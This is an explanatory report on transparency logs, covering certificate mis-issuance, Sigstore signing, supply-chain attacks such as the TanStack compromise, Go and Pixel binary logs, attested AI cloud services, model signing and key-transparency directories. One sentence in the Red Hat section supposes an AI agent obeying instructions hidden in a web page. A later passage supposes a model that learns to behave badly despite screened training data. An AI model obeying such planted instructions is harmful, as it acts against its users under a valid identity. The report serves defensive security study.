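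The interception was discovered because the attacker let one of the certificates expire. The Record reports that the service's administrators found no expired certificate on their own server, then discovered that users were receiving one on the port for encrypted connections. The investigators confirmed 90 days of interception and suspected it had lasted six months, from 18 April to 19 October. The interception ended soon after the discovery.

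Nobody has established who was responsible. Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* lists law enforcement and a break-in at the two hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode, as possibilities. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* describes the German state as the most likely culprit.

The false certificates were in the logs the whole time. An alert could have warned the administrators, who knew which certificates they had ordered, but it would have resembled the notice of a routine renewal. The administrators could also have prevented the attack by publishing a DNS record that restricted issuance to the service's own Let's Encrypt account. The messaging service's users could not have learned anything from the logs, because the false certificates were correctly logged and looked valid.

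### What detection depended on

| Case | Who noticed | Evidence | Time from issue to discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec's google.com precertificate | Google | Log entry | Four days at most | Symantec had to log everything |
| CrossCert's tests | Ayer | Log search | One day to several years | Browsers dropped Symantec |
| WoSign's github.com certificate | WoSign, then the browser makers | Name check, then a tip | One day for WoSign, 14 months for browser makers | Public inquiry |
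| WoSign's backdating | Alkemade and Mozilla | Patterns in published certificates, and SCTs | About eight months for the earliest | Browsers dropped WoSign and StartCom |
| Fina's 1.1.1.1 certificates | Members of the public | Log entries | 18 months for the first | Revocation and a block by Microsoft |
| jabber.ru | The service's administrators | An expired certificate | Up to six months | The interception ended |

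Google could recognise the google.com precertificate as false because it knew which certificates it had ordered. Cloudflare and the administrators of jabber.ru also knew what they had ordered, but no working alert notified them of the certificates they had not. Anyone else has to ask the domain owner whether a certificate was ordered, as the example.com certificates show, unless the certificate is wrong in some other way.

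Written rules let outsiders find such faults. Anyone could compare the date of an SCT from January 2016 with the deadline for SHA-1, and Zhang could cite the sections of Fina's own policy that the certificates seemed to break. Clear rules also limit a CA's excuses. When Symantec issued a SHA-1 precertificate in February 2016, it seemed to argue that this did not count as mis-issuance, but the standard's rule on precertificates contradicted that argument, and Symantec later conceded the point. The jabber.ru certificates, however, broke no rule that an outsider could test from the log.

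Someone also needs a reason to search the logs. Google was protecting its own domains and Chrome's users, and Ayer sells a monitoring service. Mozilla's investigators used crt.sh, which came from Comodo, a competitor of both Symantec and WoSign. A first discovery often prompts other people to search. Eight days after Ayer's post, *Test Certificates* (2017), a message to the CA/Browser Forum, reported 663 certificates labelled as tests, issued by many CAs. Within two days of Zhang's report, other people had found Fina certificates for an address assigned to Oracle, for private network addresses and for domain names containing spaces.

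Finally, the CA must have something to lose. Symantec answered months of questions because browser makers could stop trusting it, and its answers revealed far more than the logs had. Mozilla had never trusted Fina, so it had no such power and could only encourage the company to file an incident report. Microsoft did have that power, and began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare alerted it.

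### Whether the logs deter mis-issuance

The evidence that the logs make CAs more careful is weak. Mozilla noted that WoSign issued improper test certificates in November 2015, soon after Symantec's test certificates had caused a public scandal. CrossCert's last tests are a clearer counterexample. By then Symantec had to log all its certificates and browser makers were watching it, but CrossCert still issued certificates that a simple word search could find. Fina made a similar mistake years later.

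These cases involve carelessness, and careless staff may not think about the logs. The logs should be better at deterring a CA from deliberate fraud, since proof of fraud could end its business, but frauds that were deterred can't be counted. An outside attacker has less to fear because the sanction falls on the CA. Whoever intercepted jabber.ru was evidently willing to let the certificates appear in public logs.

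The number of cases found each year is a poor measure too. A rise could mean more mis-issuance or more searching, and nobody has a complete list of certificates from before the logs to compare with. As logging spread, the CA/Browser Forum also tightened its rules for checking control of a domain, and browser makers removed two of the worst offenders from their lists of trusted certificate authorities.

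Researchers could reduce the effect of changes in search effort by running the same automated tests on all logged certificates from different years. This would show whether CAs now break fewer of the rules that a program can check. The tests would miss certificates that look correct but that the domain owner never authorised, which are the most useful to an attacker.

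## Sigstore and the logging of software signatures

Software users need to know who published a program, just as visitors to a website need to know who runs it. Most programs include packages, which are pieces of code that other people wrote and published in an online registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A developer who installs a package usually cannot tell whether its maintainer or an impostor uploaded it. *Sigstore* (Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias, 2022) presented a system that signs software and records every signature in a public log. Sigstore is now a free service that the Linux Foundation supports.

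### The trouble with long-lived keys

Maintainers have traditionally signed software with a private key that they keep for years. They have to protect it from theft and loss, and users need a reliable way to find out which public key belongs to which maintainer. If a thief gets the private key, the maintainer has to persuade users to switch to a new one, and the thief can make the same request. PyPI accepted these signatures for years, but its review found that neither PyPI nor its users could verify many of them (PyPI, 2024).

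Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. Its method is called keyless signing, although it does use a key for a few moments. Suppose a maintainer releases a package through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for projects hosted on GitHub:

1. The release job asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement that names the project's repository, the job's script and the branch of the code. A person signing by hand logs in with an identity provider such as Google instead, and gets a token with their email address.
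2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the identity in the token and expires within minutes. Fulcio also publishes the certificate in a log.
4. The program signs the package with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, which returns an inclusion proof.
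6. The program discards the private key. The signature, certificate and proof go into a small file that accompanies the package.

A user's software can later check the package's signature, Fulcio's signature on the certificate, and the proof from Rekor. The user also has to specify which identity should have signed the package. Anyone with an email account can get a valid signature from Sigstore, so a signature from an unknown address proves very little.

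The certificate expires long before most users install the package, so the verifying software needs proof that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. It can't rely on a date supplied by the signer, because someone who recovered an old key could backdate a signature, as WoSign backdated certificates. An independent timestamp prevents this. It also means that Fulcio rarely needs to revoke certificates, because a stolen key is useless after a few minutes.

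A thief with a maintainer's login, a dishonest identity provider or an intruder at Fulcio could still obtain a certificate in the maintainer's name. Under Sigstore's *Security Model* for Fulcio, users' software must reject certificates that are not in the log, so the maintainer can find the false certificate there. Sigstore acknowledges in its general *Security model* that misbehaviour may go undetected if no outsider reads the logs. Its *Threat Model* assumes that people will run several monitors that read everything and use gossip to compare what they have read.

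### Rekor v2

Sigstore released a new version of Rekor in October 2025 that stores the log in tiles, as static certificate logs do. Users now get timestamps from a separate timestamp authority instead of from Rekor itself, so an intruder who controls only the log can no longer backdate a signature.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* lists several other changes. Each year's entries will go into a new log with its own address, and the number of entry types has fallen from eleven to two. An upload takes a few seconds because the log adds entries in batches. Sigstore also removed the search index, so maintainers who want to find signatures in their own name now need a program that reads the log. Sigstore plans to replace the index with a verifiable one, which would let users check that a search left nothing out.

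In the announcement, Sigstore promised that witnesses would soon cosign the log's checkpoints. It added the necessary code in November 2025, but the cosignatures protect users only if their software requires them. The old log is still running, and Sigstore has promised a year's notice before closing it to new entries.

### How many packages have signatures

Registries mainly use Sigstore for build provenance, a signed statement of which job built a package and from which version of the source code. Provenance often accompanies trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a registered job that presents an identity token. The maintainer then doesn't need to store an upload password that someone could steal.

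Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, measured the use of keyless signatures in September and October 2026, in samples of packages that release new versions regularly:

| Registry | Share with keyless signatures |
|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 51.4% of popular packages, 25.9% of randomly chosen ones |
| PyPI (Python) | 40% of packages |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 5.9% of releases |
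| Maven Central (Java) | 0.1% of releases |
| crates.io (Rust) | None, but 13% of packages have a record of the job that published them |

The shares are much lower when researchers count packages that rarely change. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found provenance for the latest version of only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io. PyPI (2025) reported that 17 per cent of all its uploads that year included a signed statement of this kind.

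PyPI verifies these statements when it receives them and rejects any that fail. Installers are less strict, and *PEP 740*, the Python standard that introduced the statements, makes no recommendation on whether pip, the usual Python installer, should verify them. An installer could hardly require provenance yet, because it would reject almost half of the popular npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's sample.

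Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has offered a compromise rule that can refuse a version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version of the same package. The rule is off by default, but Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on. It blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. One security fix that a maintainer had uploaded by hand caused 14 of these failures.

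Santos-Grueiro also applied the rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and the rule flagged 17. Two of these were versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, which an attacker published from the lead maintainer's account on 31 March 2026. Earlier versions had come from the project's registered release job, but the malicious ones had no provenance. In the seven attacks that the rule missed entirely, the packages had never had provenance, so its absence was not suspicious.

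Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding their own provenance, because the rule does not compare identities. A rule that compared full identities would raise alerts for 75.8 per cent of packages with at least two keyless signatures, largely because the identity includes the branch or release tag. Ignoring the branch or tag reduces the share to 13.9 per cent. Waiting a day before installing any new version would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases without any signature checks, since half of them were online for about three hours or less.

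### Valid signatures on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. All had valid signatures. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes the attack:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project's code on GitHub. An automated job that measured the size of the packages ran the proposed code.
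2. This code put malicious files in a cache that the project's jobs shared, under the name that the release job would look for. The attacker then withdrew the proposal.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job. The job loaded the malicious files and ran them.
4. The malicious code found the job's identity token in the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages directly to npm.

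The packages stole passwords and cloud keys from the computers of people who installed them. If a victim also maintained packages, the malicious code tried to infect those.

Each malicious package had provenance that named TanStack's real repository, release job and branch. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for building software, reports that this provenance was indistinguishable from that of genuine TanStack packages. The expected job had signed, so checking for its signature would not have helped. GitHub's records showed that both release jobs had failed, but standard verification tools do not check whether a job succeeded. The malicious code had broken the project's tests, so the normal publishing step never ran.

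TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. A researcher posted a detailed analysis about half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. The analysis relied on suspicious contents in the packages, not on the signature log. Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, credits the company's package scanner with detecting the attack. A program watching Rekor for TanStack's identity could have reported the signatures sooner. But they would have looked like an ordinary release, although two releases of 42 packages within six minutes might have seemed strange.

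The attacker had also labelled the malicious code as the work of "claude", with an invented GitHub address. Git, which records changes to source code, accepts any author name, so a record that attributes an action to an AI agent needs stronger evidence than a name.

Several reports stated that TanStack's packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project disagrees, because npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. At Level 3, a job must not be able to plant files in another job's cache, and its code must not be able to reach the signing credentials. The project is defending its own standard, but these two requirements would have blocked steps 2 and 4.

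They would not have stopped an attack on Red Hat three weeks later. Someone used an employee's compromised GitHub account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without review. According to Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, the release jobs built the malicious code into at least 32 packages with valid provenance. The provenance was accurate because those jobs had built the packages from that code. An AI agent that obeyed instructions hidden in a web page would likewise sign its actions with its own valid identity.

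Such attacks have continued. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten more malicious versions with valid provenance in August, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case in September. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own registered jobs.

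Provenance can still help investigators. In 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package, first through the project's release job and then with an upload token that nobody had revoked. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the project's signed statements helped responders audit the malicious activity. The later uploads had no such statements, which set them apart from the project's normal releases.

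GitHub has since stopped jobs that run untrusted code from writing to the shared cache. It also offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. That approval step would have stopped TanStack's attacker, who had only the job's token. But staged publishing is optional, as InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out. Some developers want maintainers to sign packages with their own keys as well, which npm has declined to support for a decade. Others reply that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too. That is true if the build system holds the key, but a maintainer who signs separately provides a second check, much as in staged publishing.

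### Who verifies and who watches

Nobody seems to have measured how many users verify Sigstore signatures or how many maintainers monitor the log for signatures in their name. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 practitioners, too few to estimate either number. Monitoring is probably rare. The program rekor-monitor alerts maintainers to new signatures in their name, but the security company Trail of Bits was still preparing it for production use in December 2025 (*Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, 2025).

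A more demanding check is to rebuild a package from the source code named in its provenance and compare the result with the published version. This could have exposed the TanStack packages, which contained a file that the attacker had added during the build. Solarin and colleagues automated this check and tried it on 34,005 packages. They could complete the comparison for 72.4 per cent of the npm packages with provenance, and 73.2 per cent of those matched apart from harmless differences, so only about 53 per cent passed overall.

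A mismatch is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary causes are common. In 134 cases the researchers examined, the most common cause was a different version of a build tool or another package. Sometimes the provenance named the wrong version of the source, because the release job changed the code after starting. Using provenance to find the source, instead of guessing from other records, raised the packages' pass rate by at most 3.6 percentage points.

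### Identity providers and email addresses

Keyless signing requires developers to protect a login instead of a key, and Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof that someone owns an email address. But control of an address can be bought cheaply. InfoQ quotes a developer who described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which made a password reset possible. PyPI now checks periodically for expired domains.

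Repository names can also pass to new owners. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, October 2026) reported that anyone could publish to more than 1,500 npm packages by claiming abandoned GitHub repository names. GitHub says it has released fixes. For many packages, GitHub hosts the source code, runs the release job, issues the job's identity token and owns the registry, so a single fault at GitHub can defeat several checks at once.

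PyPI lets organisations use their own identity provider, which makes them less dependent on GitHub but responsible for running the provider securely. OpenPubkey, an alternative to Sigstore, also combines logins with single-use keys. It needs less infrastructure than Sigstore but still relies on the identity provider. Docker uses it to sign its official software images, according to *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024).

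People who sign by hand also have their email address published in a certificate. They cannot have it removed later because the log is append-only. Maintainers can avoid this by signing through a release job, whose certificate names a repository instead of a person. Companies can run private copies of Fulcio and Rekor, but then outsiders cannot monitor the signatures.

Replacing the signer's email address with its hash would give little protection, since anyone could hash a list of known addresses and look for matches. Fulcio could instead combine the address with a random secret before hashing it. The signer could then prove that the address belongs to an authorised maintainer without revealing it. But maintainers could no longer find false certificates by searching the log for their own address.

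## Public logs of binaries, firmware and machine-learning models

A valid signature shows who published a program, but not whether everyone received the same version. A publisher could sign a second version that contains a back door and send it to one person. A secret court order might require this, as davek points out in *Binaries Under Doormats*. An employee or intruder might also do it without the publisher's knowledge.

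Binary transparency uses public logs to expose secret versions of a program. (A binary is a program in the form that a computer runs, rather than the source code that programmers write.) The publisher logs the hash of every release, and users' devices refuse any program whose hash is not in the log. An attacker then has to either log the secret version, which leaves public evidence that it exists, or leave it unlogged and have devices reject it. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". An internal test build, for example, can have a valid signature even though Google never meant to release it.

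### The Go checksum database

Programs in Go, a programming language from Google, usually include modules, which are packages of other people's code. The go command, the standard tool for downloading modules, has by default checked new ones against a public log since version 1.13, according to Go's page on the service. Google runs this log, called the Go checksum database.

*Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019), the database's design document, defines a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets. Under this definition, nobody has to establish who wrote a module, and even its author cannot change a version after releasing it. When a developer adds a module to a project, the go command does the following:

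1. It downloads the module, either from the site that hosts the code or from a proxy, a server that stores copies of modules, and computes its hash.
2. It looks for that version in go.sum, the project's own list of hashes. If the version is there, the command compares the two hashes and doesn't contact the database.
3. If the version is not there, the command asks the database for the matching entry and a checkpoint. If the version is new to the database, the database's server downloads the module itself and logs it before replying.
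4. The command downloads tiles and checks that the entry is in the tree. It also checks that the tree extends the last one it saw.
5. It compares the logged hash with the hash of the download and adds it to go.sum.

The command stops if any check fails or if it gets no response from the database. If it continued without a response, an attacker could get a false module accepted by blocking the connection. Developers have to list private modules as exceptions, and they can also turn the database off.

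Cox and Valsorda considered having several organisations sign each version, with the go command accepting any version signed by a majority. They rejected this because it would cost more and still leave no evidence if an attacker compromised a majority. With a log, an attacker who controls the database can try a split view, but must then show the victim the false history on every later download. A developer can make this harder by reaching the database through another organisation's proxy, because the attacker would have to compromise the proxy too.

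The protection also depends on the go command having no bugs. OSV's *GO-2026-4984* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes a bug that let a malicious proxy bypass the check. The proxy could return a valid response that contained no entry for the module, and the go command treated this as success. The proxy still could not forge a logged hash, because the database signs its checkpoints. The Go team fixed the bug in versions 1.25.10 and 1.26.3. Developers who had used an untrusted proxy also had to rebuild their go.sum files, which might contain false hashes.

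Go's checksum database can confirm that everyone who downloads a given version of a module gets the same code, but not whether that code is malicious. In February 2025, *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) reported a backdoored module with a name imitating that of BoltDB, a popular database module. It had gone unnoticed for years, and Go's proxy had kept serving a stored copy.

The log is more useful for detecting fake versions of a real module. Trail of Bits explains that maintainers can watch for entries with their module's name and get an alert when a version they did not release appears.

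### From a logged binary to its source code

A binary's hash does not show what the program does. Reading the source code would help, but only if the reader knows that the binary came from that source. A reproducible build lets the reader check this, because anyone who compiles the same source into a binary gets exactly the same bytes. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler includes details such as the time or a folder name.

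Since version 1.21, the go command can download and run a newer version of the Go toolchain, the programs that compile Go code. This would be a convenient way to deliver a back door, so the Go team made the toolchains reproducible and puts their hashes in the checksum database.

Andrew Ayer of Cert Spotter has audited the database since 2020 with a program called Source Spotter, which checks for inconsistent checkpoints and for versions with more than one hash. It now also compiles each new toolchain from source and compares the result with the logged hash. By the end of October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains released since Go 1.21.0 (Ayer 2025, *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds*).

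Go's compiler is written in Go, so a compiler with a back door could insert the same back door into every toolchain it builds. To guard against this, Ayer started from an old version of Go that a C compiler can build. He repeated the process with two C compilers on two versions of Linux and got identical results.

Ayer found no attack, but found some harmless irregularities. Google had built one version for one type of processor with the wrong setting. The log also contains a toolchain with an invalid version number, which Google released by mistake and cannot remove. The macOS toolchains contain Google's signatures, which nobody else can reproduce, so Source Spotter removes the signatures before comparing the toolchains.

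Google could still have given Source Spotter different source code from everyone else. Ayer therefore publishes a hash of each source file he downloads, so other people can compare it with their own copy.

### Pixel firmware

Google also logs the system software for its Pixel phones, from the Pixel 6 onwards. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, each entry contains a build fingerprint, which is a readable name for the version, and a VBMeta digest, which is a hash covering the data the phone uses to verify its software at start-up.

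If someone steals Google's signing key and signs a malicious version, a phone may accept it, but it will not be in the log. The phone does not check the log itself, so the owner has to connect it to a computer, read out the two items and run a program that checks an inclusion proof, as Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes. Google treats the consistency proof as optional for owners, because other parties continually check that the log only grows.

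Few owners are likely to do any of this. The basic procedure also relies on the phone to report its own digest, so malicious software could report the digest of a genuine version. Google offers a fuller procedure for people who want more confidence.

The log does not connect a Pixel release to readable source code either. Google audits the code before each release, and owners have to trust those audits. If an attacker hid a back door in code that Google uses and the audit missed it, the malicious release would appear in the log like any other.

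In May 2026, Google extended its logging to its production Android apps and to the parts of Android that it updates through its app store. Google promises that any attempt to deploy a one-off version "will be detectable". But someone has to obtain that version and compare it with the log, and the victim is the person most likely to have it.

### Private Cloud Compute

Users of a cloud service never receive the software, so they cannot hash it. Remote attestation lets a server prove what it is running. As the server starts, protected hardware hashes the software being loaded. The hardware signs these hashes, called measurements, with a key that is difficult to extract. A user's device can check the signature before it sends any data.

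Apple combined attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers have to read a request to answer it, so Apple cannot encrypt it all the way through, as it does with messages between users. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes this process:

1. The device contacts Apple's system through another company's relay, which hides its internet address. Apple's load balancer returns a small group of available servers without knowing who is asking.
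2. The device checks the servers' certificates and attestations. It accepts only servers whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
4. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The device automatically enforces the check on every request. Hiding the user's identity matters because an attacker who had compromised a single server could otherwise direct a particular person's requests to it.

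Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates come out earlier. A device may therefore trust a release before outsiders can inspect it, although Apple cannot change the release once its hash is in the log. Because Apple publishes the source code of only some components, outsiders have to study the binaries and cannot rebuild the whole system as Ayer rebuilds Go.

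To help them, Apple provides a research environment that runs the server software on a Mac and can check the log's consistency. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. A researcher at the security company Sentry used the environment to find a flaw in the program that prepares a server at start-up. An attacker could have used it to undermine the system's privacy guarantees, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Apple paid $150,000 for the report. Comparing hashes with the log would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in Apple's genuine software.

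Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple certified a key that it held outside the protected hardware, it could use that key to sign false measurements that matched a published release. Users' devices would accept the server, and the log would contain nothing unusual.

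Apple's page on the audit reports says that an outside observer monitors the company's checks on new servers and that Apple has commissioned an independent audit of how it sets them up. These measures make such fraud harder, but users' devices cannot repeat the checks, so users have to trust the observer and the auditor.

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers, with processors from Intel and NVIDIA. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation of the most sensitive components depends on at least two independent vendors, and a second log lists all the hardware. Requiring two vendors answers part of the objection, because one company's keys would no longer be enough to forge those attestations. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

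### Google and WhatsApp

Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and publishes the hashes of its server programs before they handle users' requests. But according to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025), Google compares the servers' attestations with its own internal list of accepted values. A server that passes receives a secret key, and the user's device checks that the server has this key. Users therefore depend on Google to make the comparison correctly. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later. For the first release, it hired the security company NCC Group (2025), whose review included the program that matches binaries to the log.

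WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI models on users' messages, for example to summarise them, is closer to Apple's design. The app compares a server's measurements with a log held by Cloudflare, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, does not control the log. The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) says that the log covers model weights as well as programs. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Logged items can expire, which prevents Meta from returning to an old version with a known flaw.

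Meta uses processors from AMD and NVIDIA, whose hardware signs the attestations. Users therefore have to trust the chip makers and the physical security of Meta's data centres. Meta acknowledges that data travels unencrypted between some of the graphics processors, where someone with the right equipment might intercept it.

| System | Who makes the check | Is it enforced? | What outsiders have found |
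|---|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | The go command, for each new module version | Yes, unless the developer turns it off | Harmless irregularities in toolchains |
| Pixel firmware log | The phone's owner, by hand | No | No known case |
| Private Cloud Compute | The user's device, before it sends a request | Yes | A flaw in the published software |
| Private AI Compute | Google's servers, against an internal list | Yes, but only by Google at launch | No known case beyond the commissioned review |
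| Private Processing | The WhatsApp app, before it sends a request | Yes | No known case |

Users may not notice these differences. In a user study, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) found that more transparency made people more comfortable sharing personal data, but that they had misconceptions about what transparency meant.

### Signing models and datasets

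Many developers download a model that someone else trained, and they need to know that nobody has altered it since. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. A publisher signs a model as follows:

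1. The tool hashes every file that belongs to the model. These include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. It signs the manifest. The publisher can use Sigstore, which links the signature to a login, or supply a certificate or an ordinary key pair.
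4. It saves the signature and manifest in a separate file, so the model's own files do not change.
5. If the publisher chose Sigstore, the signature also goes into a public log. With an ordinary key pair, logging is optional.

The recipient hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. With Sigstore, the recipient also checks the signer's identity, as in the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

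One signature is enough for a model of any size. For a one-terabyte model in 200 files, the hashes in the manifest take up only 6,400 bytes. However, the recipient has to read the whole terabyte to verify the model, which takes over eight minutes at two gigabytes a second. Hashing several files at once can shorten this.

The OpenSSF format also covers datasets, so a developer can confirm that training data is what the signer released. If someone alters a signed dataset, the manifest shows which file changed but not which record within it. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, two sites that distribute models, had integrated the format by July 2025.

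### What a model signature cannot show

A model signature identifies the exact weights the signer published. It does not show whether they are safe or how the signer produced them. A publisher can sign a dataset and a model together, but the signature does not prove that the model was trained on that data. Checking this the way Ayer checks Go would mean repeating the training and getting identical weights. This would be very expensive for a large model, and small differences in the order of calculations usually change the result.

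Even proof that a model was trained on a particular dataset would not show whether the model is safe. Suppose a publisher screens a dataset for harmful material and finds none, but a model trained on it still learns to behave badly. The publisher could sign and log the dataset, the screening result and the model's weights, and every signature would be valid.

The signatures would become useful once someone noticed the model's bad behaviour. Investigators could confirm they were testing the same weights other people had downloaded, and the publisher could not quietly replace the dataset with a harmless one. Users of a model that runs only on a company's servers have no files to hash, so they would need attestation that covers the weights, as WhatsApp's does. Attestation could also show which model and program an AI agent was running, but recording what the agent did would require a separate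 system.

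## Key transparency for encrypted messaging

Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt each message so that only the recipient's devices can read it. But the sender's app first needs the recipient's public key, which it gets from the company that runs the service. Key transparency lets users' devices check that the company gives everyone the same key for a given person. It adapts the certificate log to a directory with billions of entries, most of them belonging to private individuals.

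### How a false key exposes messages

Suppose Bob wants to send Alice a message, and an eavesdropper called Mallory controls the provider's server. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, describes the attack:

1. Bob's app asks the server for Alice's public key, and the server returns Mallory's key instead.
2. Bob's app encrypts the message with Mallory's key.
3. Mallory decrypts the message and reads it, and can also change it.
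4. Mallory encrypts it again with Alice's real key and forwards it to her.

Neither Alice nor Bob notices anything. Yen, who works on Signal, considers the attack unlikely because it would take a privileged insider or someone who could defeat the security of a major cloud provider. *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023) points out that a provider might also swap keys by choice or because a government compelled it to.

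Users can detect the attack by comparing safety numbers, codes that the Signal app computes from both users' keys. If Alice and Bob see the same number, they have the right keys. *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (Teng and Rasmussen, 2024) reports that few users make such comparisons regularly. Alice and Bob have to meet or use another channel they trust, and repeat the comparison whenever one of them reinstalls the app or gets a new phone. Almost every comparison finds nothing wrong, so users have little encouragement to keep making them.

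### CONIKS

*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a directory that users' devices can check automatically. About once an hour, the provider puts all the entries into a Merkle tree and signs a checkpoint, which also contains a hash of the previous one.

A certificate log sorts its entries by order of arrival, but CONIKS gives each user a fixed position. The position is a string of bits that describes a path down the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Real positions have 256 bits, but three are enough for an example:

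```
              root
            /      \
          0          1
        /   \      Alice
      00     01    (110)
     Bob    Carol
    (000)   (011)
```

Each entry sits just deep enough to have its own branch. The provider proves that Bob's entry is in the directory by supplying the hashes of Carol's and Alice's entries, which the app uses to recompute the top hash.

The fixed positions also allow a short proof of absence. Suppose Dave's position would be 010. The provider shows the path to 01, where the only entry has the position 011. If Dave were in the directory, the tree would split again there. If a branch has no entries, the provider shows that it is empty.

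Proofs like these could reveal who uses the service. If a position were simply the hash of a username, someone who saw Carol's position in Dave's proof could hash a list of likely names until one matched. CONIKS therefore calculates positions with a verifiable random function (VRF):

position = SHA-256(VRF(secret key, username))

Only the holder of the secret key can compute a VRF, but anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The same name always gives the same result. Otherwise, the provider could give Alice two entries, one for her phone to check and another to show Bob. The 2015 paper used a slightly simpler function for the same purpose, and a later revision switched to a VRF.

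Each entry contains a hash of the username, the keys and a random number, so the hash alone reveals neither the name nor the keys. When Bob looks Alice up, the provider gives him her keys and the random number, and his app recomputes the hash. With about four billion users in the directory, a lookup uses roughly 1.2 kilobytes of data.

After every checkpoint, Alice's phone also requests the proof for her own entry and compares the listed keys with the ones it expects. The provider can leave out hashes that have not changed since the previous hour. If 1 per cent of four billion users change or add a key each day, an hourly check uses 736 bytes on average, or about 17.6 kilobytes a day.

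A new user does not have to wait for the next checkpoint. The provider signs a promise, much like an SCT, to add the user's key, and the user's app later checks that the provider has added the key.

### SEEMless and Parakeet

CONIKS replaces old keys in the tree, so a provider could insert a false key for Alice at 10:00 and restore the real one at 11:00. To catch this, Alice's phone has to check every checkpoint, including those published while it was off. More frequent checkpoints would let new keys take effect sooner but add to the phone's work. By Melara and colleagues' formula, a checkpoint every minute would raise the daily download from 17.6 to about 780 kilobytes.

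*SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) reduced the delay before a new key takes effect from an hour to less than a minute. *Parakeet* (Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2023) describes how the SEEMless directory keeps old keys. Alice's first key has the label "Alice|1". When she changes it, the provider adds her new key as "Alice|2" and another entry, "Alice|1|stale", which marks the first key as out of date. A VRF turns each label into a hidden position.

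A false key now leaves a lasting entry, so Alice's phone can find it even after weeks offline. The phone checks that the provider marked each old key as stale when it added the next one. It also gets proofs of absence, which show that her current key has no stale mark and that no newer key exists. The amount of checking depends on how often her key has changed, not on how many checkpoints she has missed. However, at least one honest auditor has to check every update to confirm that the provider has not removed anything.

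SEEMless needs a lot of storage because it keeps enough data to reconstruct every past state of the tree. Malvai and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, designed Parakeet for a service as large as WhatsApp, which then had two billion users. Parakeet keeps only the current tree and records in each entry when the provider added it. They estimated that, with 10 million key updates a day, SEEMless would need 21.4 terabytes in the first year and Parakeet would need 0.87 terabytes. A directory of one billion users would need about 850 gigabytes.

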